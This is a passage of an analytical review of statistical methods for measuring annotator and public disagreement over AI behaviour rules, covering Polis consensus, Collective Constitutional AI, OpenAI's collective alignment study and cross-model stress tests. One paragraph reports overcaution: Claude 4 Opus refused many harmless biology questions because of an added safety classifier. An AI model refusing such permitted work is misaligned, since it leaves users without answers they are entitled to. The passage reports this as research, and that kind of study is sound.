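Simulations that treat every rating as coming from a new person make samples look more informative than they are. Some annotators are stricter than others on everything, so their ratings of different items are related. If personal strictness accounts for a share ρ of the variance, and each of *n* people judges *m* items, their ratings are worth

$$\frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

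independent ratings for estimating the group's average on those items. With ten people, 100 items and ρ = 0.1, the 1,000 ratings are worth only 92. Adding more items would never raise this above 100.

In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters by drawing repeated samples from real datasets. With 5,000 ratings from DICES-350, the p-value for comparing majority labels was 0.019 when they drew raters separately for each item and 0.045 when they kept each person's ratings together. The best number of raters for comparing average label distributions rose from 40 to 100 per item. Each p-value is an estimate from 1,000 simulated samples, so the exact numbers are uncertain. In the toxicity data, each set of raters judged a batch of 20 comments, and taking the batches into account raised the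 number of ratings needed to compare majority labels from 500 to 2,500.

Batches can also create false group differences. Suppose that raters call 20% of comments toxic in a mild batch and 60% in a harsh one, regardless of gender. If 80% of the men judge the harsh batch and 80% of the women judge the mild one, men will call 52% of comments toxic and women 28%. To avoid this, analysts should compare men and women within the same batch and shuffle labels only within batches, which requires a record of who judged which batch. *Who and What?* (2026), a study of why annotations vary, reports that none of its datasets includes batch identifiers and that researchers cannot always reconstruct them.

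### Weights and effective sample size

Weighting lets a sample represent a population with different proportions, but it usually makes the overall average less precise. If person *i* has weight $w_i$, the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

This is the number of equally weighted people whose average answer would be just as precise. The formula follows from the variance of a weighted average, which is the variance of one answer times $\sum w_i^2/(\sum w_i)^2$. It assumes that answers vary about equally in every group.

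Suppose a sample has 90 people from a majority and 10 from a minority, and the analyst wants the two groups to count equally. Each majority member gets a weight of 50/90, or 0.56, and each minority member a weight of 50/10, or 5. The weights add up to 100 and their squares to about 278, so the effective sample size is 10,000/278, or 36. The standard error of overall approval rises from 5 to about 8 percentage points.

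The extra noise comes from the ten minority members, who now determine half of the result. If one of them changes from no to yes, overall approval rises by 5 points instead of 1. Weighting gives their answers more influence but adds no information about the rest of the minority.

Recruiting 50 people from each group avoids this problem, but the analyst then has to weight the answers to describe the whole population:

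| | 90 majority, 10 minority | 50 from each group |
|---|---|---|
| Effective sample size with population weights | 100 | 61 |
| Effective sample size with equal group weights | 36 | 100 |
| Standard error of the gap between groups | 17 points | 10 points |

Equal recruitment is therefore better for comparing the groups, whichever weights the analyst later uses for the overall average.

### Small intersecting groups

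Combining characteristics quickly produces small groups. Two genders, four age bands and five countries make 40 combinations, and a panel of 200 people would average five in each. Separate estimates for groups this small are noisy, but merging the groups can hide real differences between them.

Partial pooling is a compromise. It pulls each group's average towards the overall average, and pulls small groups further:

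$$\hat\theta_g=b_g\,\bar x_g+(1-b_g)\,\bar x,\qquad b_g=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2/n_g}$$

Here $\bar x_g$ is the average among the $n_g$ people in the group, and $\bar x$ is the overall average. σ² is the variance among people within a group, and τ² is the variance between the groups' true averages. Suppose overall approval is 50%, the true group averages have a standard deviation of 10 points, and one group's observed approval is 80%. If that group has ten people, *b* is 0.29 and the estimate is 59%. If it has 100, *b* is 0.8 and the estimate is 74%.

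A Bayesian multilevel model estimates τ² from all the groups together and gives the uncertainty of each group's average. It can also pull the estimated average for a group such as young Indian women towards what their age, gender and country would predict, instead of towards the overall average. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita et al.) cites 2023 work that used such models to study how raters' demographics affect their judgements of chatbot safety.

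Partial pooling can hide a small group that truly differs, such as the few annotators who recognize coded language, because it pulls their average towards the majority's. Analysts should therefore publish the raw counts alongside the pooled estimates. Partial pooling also helps little with only two or three groups, because the variance between groups, τ², is hard to estimate from so few. The result then depends heavily on what the analyst assumed about τ² beforehand.

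### Many groups tested at once

If an analyst runs independent tests on 20 groups that do not differ, using the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. Holm's method keeps that chance at 5% or below. The analyst sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. With p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.20, the thresholds are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so only the two smallest count as significant.

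Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos apply Holm's method to the groups within one characteristic, such as race. One of their datasets records ten characteristics, so the chance of at least one false positive across all ten could still be as high as 40%. In their appendix, they also suggest an error rate of 0.95 for a 5% threshold. By the usual definition this should be 0.05, so users need to check how the software uses the setting.

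Correcting for multiple tests only helps if each p-value is sound. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos use a one-sample t-test to compare a group's score with the scores of random groups. The standard form of this test checks whether the group's score equals the *average* random score. With 100 random scores, that average is estimated so precisely that more than 80% of randomly formed groups would count as significant. Fewer of their published scores are significant than this would suggest, so the software may work differently. Running it on shuffled labels would show whether it does. A safer test is to count how many shuffled scores are at least as extreme as the real one, but they found this too slow.

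### A design for two groups

Suppose a developer can pay for 8,000 ratings to compare two groups, and everyone judges the same items. Answers are split about evenly, and differences in how strict raters are account for a tenth of the variance. The true gap between the groups has a standard deviation of 15 points across items.

| | 20 people per group, 200 items | 100 people per group, 40 items | 500 people per group, 8 items |
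|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the gap on one item | 16 points | 7 points | 3 points |
| Standard error of the average gap on these items | 5.1 points | 2.5 points | 1.5 points |
| Standard error of the average gap on all similar items | 5.2 points | 3.4 points | 5.5 points |
| Expected squared gap if the groups do not differ | 0.025 | 0.005 | 0.001 |

The middle design is best for drawing conclusions about similar items that nobody rated. With 20 people per group, the result depends too much on who takes part, and with eight items, it depends too much on which items the developer picks. The best design would use more items and fewer people if the gap varied more between items, and the reverse if people differed more in how strict they are.

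The developer would recruit 100 people from each group and draw the 40 items at random from the kinds of request it wants to learn about. Asking everyone to judge ten of the items again a few weeks later adds 2,000 ratings and shows how much of the disagreement is stable. On a five-point scale, 100 people per group are also enough for a rough histogram, since a bar that contains 20% of a group has a standard error of 4 percentage points.

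The correction subtracts about 0.005 from each squared gap, as much as a true gap of 7 points would contribute. To test the average corrected gap, the developer can shuffle the group labels among the 200 people 1,000 times, keeping each person's answers together. Claims about individual items need more caution because, without a correction for multiple tests, about two of the 40 items would appear significant even if the groups agreed on everything. Without that correction, the study has an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point gap on a given item. Under the strictest of Holm's thresholds, 0.05/40, the gap would have to be about 29 points for the same chance.

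If the groups make up 90% and 10% of users, weighting the answers to describe all users reduces the effective sample size from 200 to 122. This raises the standard error of overall approval on one item from 3.5 to 4.5 points. The weighting does not affect the comparison between the groups.

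## Stakeholders, users and AI companies

A developer can reduce the standard error by recruiting more annotators or users, but there are only a few AI companies to recruit. Another problem is that organizations such as charities and trade associations each submit one position on behalf of members who may disagree with each other.

Researchers have asked the public to judge rules for AI systems and compared the behaviour of models from several companies. The two public exercises described here, one involving Anthropic and one run by OpenAI, recruited individuals and did not ask organizations for their positions. Measuring disagreement among organizations, or among companies' policies, has so far mostly been proposed rather than done.

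### A constitution based on public votes

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, asked Americans to help write a constitution, a list of principles for training a language model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,002 adults voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements about how an AI should behave. After casting at least 30 votes, participants could add their own statements.

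The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, but only of people who had recently read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. The researchers added this filter because pilots without it had attracted spam. Participants submitted 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after moderators removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant suggestions.

To describe disagreement on each statement, Huang and colleagues used a polarization index:

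$$PI = 1-\left|\frac{n_{\text{agree}}-n_{\text{disagree}}}{n_{\text{total}}}\right|$$

If nobody passes, the index is twice the share of people on the smaller side, the same quantity that Can and colleagues calculate for a pair of responses. The median across statements was 0.25, or a split of about 7 to 1. It was 0.23 in a second version that also accounts for people who passed. Huang and colleagues conclude that participants mostly agreed about how chatbots should behave. However, the median also depends on which statements people submit. Few people would vote against a statement that AI should be respectful, and a set with many such statements will have a low median even if people are deeply divided on the rest.

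### Support in every opinion group

The researchers did not use this index to choose the principles. They used Polis (also written Pol.is), the Computational Democracy Project's platform, which looks for statements with support in every opinion group. It works as follows:

1. Fill in each missing vote with the average vote on that statement.
2. Use principal components to place each person on a two-dimensional map, so that people who vote alike are close together.
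3. Run k-means with several numbers of groups, and keep the number that separates people best.
4. In each group, estimate the chance that a member agrees with a statement. The estimate is the number of "agree" votes plus 1, divided by the number of votes plus 2, so it starts at one half when nobody has voted.
5. Multiply these chances together.

The result is called group-aware consensus:

$$\text{GAC}(s)=\prod_{g} P(\text{agree}\mid g,s)$$

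High consensus is different from low overall disagreement. The next table illustrates this difference with three statements in a population with opinion groups of 90 and 10 people. The table omits the small adjustment from step 4.

| | Agree in the group of 90 | Agree in the group of 10 | Pairwise disagreement | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the majority agrees | 100% | 0% | 0.18 | 0 |
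| Most people in both groups agree | 80% | 80% | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Nobody agrees | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The statement that the whole minority rejects has a consensus score of 0, even though it causes less disagreement than the one with 80% support in both groups. According to the Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, the score is designed so that even one small group united against a statement can prevent it from scoring highly.

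Huang and colleagues found two opinion groups. They selected the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution, and the lowest score they accepted was 0.723. The score is the product of the probabilities of agreement in each group, so a statement needs at least 72.3% support in both groups to reach 0.723, or 85% in each if support is equal. With five groups and equal support, it would need about 94% in each. Cut-offs are therefore not comparable between exercises with different numbers of groups.

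*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is a kind of majority rule. The cut-off requires much more than a simple majority, but it protects a minority only if the clustering separates it from everyone else. Huang and colleagues report groups of 708 and 386 people, although these add up to more than the 1,002 participants. If 50 people in the smaller group reject a statement and the other 336 accept it, support in that group is 87%. If 90% of the larger group also agrees, the score is 0.78 and the statement enters the constitution despite the 50 objections.

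About half the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. A model trained on it performed about as well in language and mathematics as one trained on Anthropic's version, and showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested.

### Scores that do not depend on one set of groups

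There is no single right way to identify opinion groups, as the Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Group* acknowledges. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter in the study of *bridging*, which means support from people who otherwise disagree.

Another platform, Remesh, usually works with given groups, such as Israelis and Palestinians in a peacebuilding project. It scores a statement by its lowest approval rate in any group. Blair and colleagues compare the two platforms' scores for a statement that 60 of 100 people approve:

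| | Approve in a group of 70 | Approve in a group of 30 | Polis score | Remesh score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same approval rate | 42 (60%) | 18 (60%) | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Same number of people | 30 (43%) | 30 (100%) | 0.43 | 0.43 |

Remesh favours a statement that is equally popular in both groups. Polis favours a statement with as many supporters in the small group as in the large group, even though most of the large group does not approve of it.

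Their main criticism is that both platforms rely on a single division into groups. In approval data from the 2007 French presidential election, 47% of voters approved of the centrist François Bayrou. He came 11th of 12 candidates on the Polis score because of how the algorithm had grouped the voters, but first on both measures that Blair and colleagues propose.

One of these measures avoids clustering by comparing pairs of people who approve a statement. Up to a constant, the score is

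$$B(x)=a_x^2\,\bar d_x$$

where $a_x$ is the share of people who approve statement *x*, and $\bar d_x$ is the average share of all statements on which two of those people differ. If 60% of people approve a statement and they differ on 40% of statements, the score is 0.36 × 0.4 = 0.144. A statement that 80% approve scores only 0.064 if its supporters differ on 10% of statements. If everybody agreed on everything, all scores would be 0, so the measure is suited to ranking statements within one exercise rather than comparing exercises.

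Blair and colleagues also tested the effect of missing votes by removing votes from two French elections and comparing the resulting rankings with those from the full data. The Polis ranking became noticeably less accurate when fewer than half the votes remained. When they simulated the way Polis chooses which statements to show, the ranking at low voting rates was negatively correlated with the true one. Their own measures remained stable.

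In Collective Constitutional AI, participants cast at most 14% of the possible votes on the final 275 statements, so its opinion groups may be unreliable. However, the elections had only 12 and 16 candidates, and may not be a good guide to an exercise with hundreds of statements. Blair and colleagues did not test their measures on rules for AI.

### OpenAI's collective alignment study

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares public preferences with the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all able to read English and a third of them living in the United States. Each person ranked four responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts for which the best response was debatable, and explained their choices. A reasoning model then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec.

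On average, people agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure does not show how much participants agreed with one another. If it is the share of pairs of responses that people put in the same order as the model, it is compatible with very different levels of disagreement:

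| How participants compare with the model | Average agreement with the model | Chance that two participants disagree |
|---|---|---|
| On every pair, 80% of people agree with it | 80% | 32% |
| On 60% of pairs everyone agrees with it, and on the rest half do | 80% | 20% |
| On 80% of pairs everyone agrees with it, and on the rest nobody does | 80% | 0% |

In the bottom row, OpenAI could satisfy everyone by changing the Model Spec. In the top row, any change would leave some people dissatisfied.

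OpenAI based its proposals on preferences shared across participants and left their disagreements to future research, so the study does not show whether opinion on political or sexual content was polarized. OpenAI acknowledges that some disagreements reflect cultural divides, where no single default will satisfy everyone. It published the data, so other researchers could look for groups with opposing views or compare countries. However, countries outside the United States had fewer than 40 participants on average, and each participant saw at most 20 prompts.

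OpenAI developed changes to the Model Spec in two ways. In one, a reasoning model proposed changes and kept those that brought the Model Spec's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals. The automated method can favour majorities. If 60 of 100 people prefer one response but the Model Spec ranks the other higher, reversing that ranking raises average agreement from 40% to 60% but still leaves 40 people dissatisfied.

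After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest. According to the LLMBase news summary *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the changes covered guidelines on political content. Reviewers also considered risks that the participants' rankings could not show, such as large-scale manipulation under a more permissive rule. OpenAI did not ask participants whether they supported the final proposals.

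In OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company says it is investing in collective alignment and other forms of public feedback.

### Comparing models from different companies

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025; a different team from the one behind *Diverging Preferences*) compared 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They used language models to write requests that bring two values into conflict. In one, a user wants a paragraph promising the board that moving to cloud computing will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. A model has to choose between following the instruction and giving sound business advice.

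For each request, Claude 4 Opus described a range of possible responses, from strongly opposing a value (0) to strongly favouring it (6), and then matched each model's response to this scale. The disagreement score is the standard deviation of the 12 results. Zhang and colleagues calculated it for both values and kept the higher one:

$$D=\max_{v\in\{v_1,v_2\}}\text{SD}\left(r_1^v,\ldots,r_{12}^v\right)$$

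The researchers counted a score of 1.5 or more as high disagreement. Of about 300,000 scenarios, more than 220,000 produced significant disagreement between at least two models, and more than 70,000 produced substantial disagreement across most of them. Removing similar scenarios left 43,960 with high disagreement. These numbers do not measure how often models disagree in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the requests to provoke disagreement.

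The score measures dispersion, not whether the models split into opposing groups. With six models at 0 and six at 3, the score is 1.5. With 11 models at 0 and one at 6, it is about 1.7, although only one model differs from the rest. Zhang and colleagues therefore counted separately how often a model was at least 4 points away from nine or more of the others. Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were the most frequent outliers.

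In the high-disagreement scenarios, Claude models expressed ethical responsibility and intellectual integrity more often than the other models. OpenAI's models more often expressed efficiency and professional excellence, while Gemini and Grok more often expressed emotional depth and critical thinking. On other values, such as business effectiveness, models from the same company did not follow a common pattern.

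These results are imperfect evidence of differences between companies because five of the models were from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, and one each from Google and xAI. If only the five Claude models dissent on a yes/no question, 35 of the 66 pairs of models (53%) disagree, compared with 11 pairs (17%) if only Grok dissents. In both cases, one of the four companies dissents, so half the pairs of companies disagree.

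Models from the same company also disagreed, with high disagreement in 20,790 scenarios among Claude models and 26,295 among OpenAI's. Some of these differences came from safeguards around a model. For instance, Claude 4 Opus refused many harmless biology questions that Claude 4 Sonnet answered, mainly because Anthropic had added a separate classifier to block dangerous requests.

A model's behaviour may also differ from what its developer intended. Zhang and colleagues asked three models to judge whether five OpenAI models followed the Model Spec. In 24% of randomly chosen scenarios, a majority of the judges found a problem with at least one of the five, or could not rule one out. The judges often disagreed with one another, so part of this figure may reflect unclear rules rather than models breaking them. Either way, a single response is weak evidence of a company's policy.

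The measurement also depended heavily on Claude. The list of values came from conversations with Claude, Claude models wrote about two thirds of the requests, and Claude 4 Opus graded every response. Repeating the grading with other models would show how much the grades depend on the choice of model.

### Four companies and one rule

Disagreement among companies is easier to define if each has a clear policy. Suppose four companies each decide whether their models should comply with a certain kind of request. They can split 4–0, 3–1 or 2–2, so the share of the six pairs of companies that disagree can only be 0, 1/2 or 2/3.

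Suppose one company serves 70% of users, the others serve 10% each, and each person uses only one company's models. The user-weighted figure is the chance that two randomly drawn users are subject to different rules. For a yes/no question, this is 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of users whose company answers yes.

| Split | Share of pairs of companies that disagree | User-weighted chance |
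|---|---|---|
| All four agree | 0 | 0 |
| The large company dissents | 1/2 | 0.42 |
| One small company dissents | 1/2 | 0.18 |
| Two against two | 2/3 | 0.32 |

A 2–2 split produces the most disagreement between companies, but users are more likely to face different rules from each other when the large company differs from the other three. The unweighted figure is better for studying how companies make policy, and the weighted figure is better for studying what users encounter. Neither figure measures what users want, because people may dislike the rule of the company they use.

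A standard error for either figure would mean little if these four companies are the only ones of interest, because there is no larger population to sample. The formula for the standard error of a share in a finite population makes this explicit:

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\cdot\frac{N-n}{N-1}}$$

Here *N* is the number of companies in the population and *n* is the number in the study. When the study includes every company, *N* − *n* is 0, so the standard error is also 0. Leaving out the second fraction would treat the four companies as a sample from a very large population and give a standard error of 22 percentage points for a 3–1 split.

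The result can still be wrong for other reasons. If an analyst misreads one company's policy in a 3–1 split, the true split is either 4–0 or 2–2, so the share of company pairs that disagree would be 0 or 2/3 instead of 1/2. Market shares may also be uncertain. If the large company dissents and serves between 60% and 80% of users, the user-weighted chance of disagreement is between 0.48 and 0.32. Reporting these alternatives is more useful than reporting a standard error. Sampling error does matter if the analyst studies a random selection of rules and wants to generalize to others, or infers each policy from a sample of model responses.

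### Who chooses the groups and weights

In both public exercises, the organizers made decisions that could affect the outcome. OpenAI chose the prompts and responses and decided which proposals to adopt. Huang and colleagues wrote 21 statements to start the voting, seven of which drew on Anthropic's constitution. They also removed statements they could not implement through a constitution, such as one saying the AI should report illegal activity. They acknowledge that many of these choices were subjective. *Computing Consensus* (2026) makes the broader criticism that technologists who claim AI can save democracy, including the developers of Polis, are promoting a particular idea of what democracy is.

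When organized interests take part, the list of participants can determine the result. Suppose six trade associations oppose a rule and four charities support it. Most participants oppose the rule, and 24 of the 45 pairs of organizations disagree (53%). If the six associations have to submit a joint response, four participants support the rule and one opposes it, and only 40% of pairs disagree. Organizations that expect all participants to be weighted equally therefore have a reason to split up or recruit allies.

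Scores that require support in every group give people an incentive to be counted as a separate group. If 50 of 1,000 people oppose a statement and everyone is in one group, the statement's approval is 95%. If those 50 count as a separate group, the statement's Remesh score is 0 and its Polis score is close to 0. On a platform that finds groups from votes, a campaign could try to create such a group by telling its supporters to vote the same way on many statements.

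The pairwise score from Blair and colleagues prevents this strategy but allows another. A statement scores higher when its supporters disagree about other things, so they could raise its score by pretending to disagree. Suppose 60% of people approve a statement and pairs of them normally differ on 20% of statements, which gives a score of 0.072. If they vote at random on everything else, they differ on about half of the statements and the score rises to about 0.18. Blair and colleagues acknowledge that their approach does not distinguish strategic votes from real differences of opinion. Participants could also submit many versions of one statement, which would give that issue more influence on everyone's score.

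Organizers can make manipulation harder by fixing the groups, weights and moderation rules before voting starts. They can also publish the individual votes, as Huang and colleagues did, so that outsiders can check whether the result depends on the chosen groups. A developer with a stake in the outcome could leave these decisions to an independent body.

### Rewarding low polarization

A developer might go further and train a model to give responses with low polarization scores. Critics can object that this would favour bland answers. Suppose everyone rates one response 3 out of 5, while 80 people rate another response 5 and 20 rate it 1. The second has a higher average, 4.2, but variance, nDFU and the Esteban–Ray index are all lower for the first, so the training would favour it. All three measures would be just as low for a response that everyone rated 1.

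Collective Constitutional AI offers limited evidence that broad support for a set of principles does not always lead to evasive answers. Its principles had to appeal to both opinion groups. On a survey of political opinions, the model trained on them matched the views of every political group slightly less well than the model trained on Anthropic's constitution. Huang and colleagues think this is because the first model more often declined to give an opinion. However, it was more likely to answer controversial questions that evidence can settle. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists consider the landing real, while the other model refused to answer.

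Rewarding low polarization could also suppress minority views. If a few annotators recognize coded language that everyone else misses, a developer could lower the polarization score by removing those annotators. Requiring support in every group prevents a majority from imposing a new rule on a recognized minority, but it can also block a rule that the minority needs. If everyone in the minority and 40% of the majority want a protection, its consensus score is 0.40, far below the cut-off that Huang and colleagues used. The existing behaviour then continues, even if it harms the minority.

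Thorburn, Polukarov and Ventre, in *Polarization as Probabilistic Dependence*, argue that many polarization measures are unsafe to minimize because they reach their lowest value only when everyone is alike. They propose *sortedness*, which measures how far people's answers to different questions, or other characteristics, depend on one another:

$$S=1-\frac{H(X_1,\ldots,X_n)-\max_i H(X_i)}{\sum_i H(X_i)-\max_i H(X_i)}$$

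Here $H(X_i)$ is the entropy of the answers to one question, and $H(X_1,\ldots,X_n)$ is the entropy of the combinations of answers. If 50 people say yes to two questions and 50 say no to both, sortedness is 1. If 25 people give each of the four possible combinations, sortedness is 0, although people are still evenly split on each question. Low sortedness therefore does not imply agreement.

Reducing sortedness may still require changing people's minds. To get from the two camps to the four equal combinations, 50 of the 100 people would each have to change one answer, even though the totals for each question would stay the same. Thorburn and colleagues recognize that fixed individual opinions may limit how far sortedness can fall without changing overall opinion. Sortedness also cannot be calculated for a single question, so it cannot help in choosing between two responses to one prompt.

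Low polarization among companies can also be a poor goal. If half of users want a model to comply with a request and half want it to refuse, four companies with the same rule would have a disagreement score of 0 but leave half of users dissatisfied. If two companies complied and two refused, the score would be highest, but every user could choose a company whose rule they preferred.
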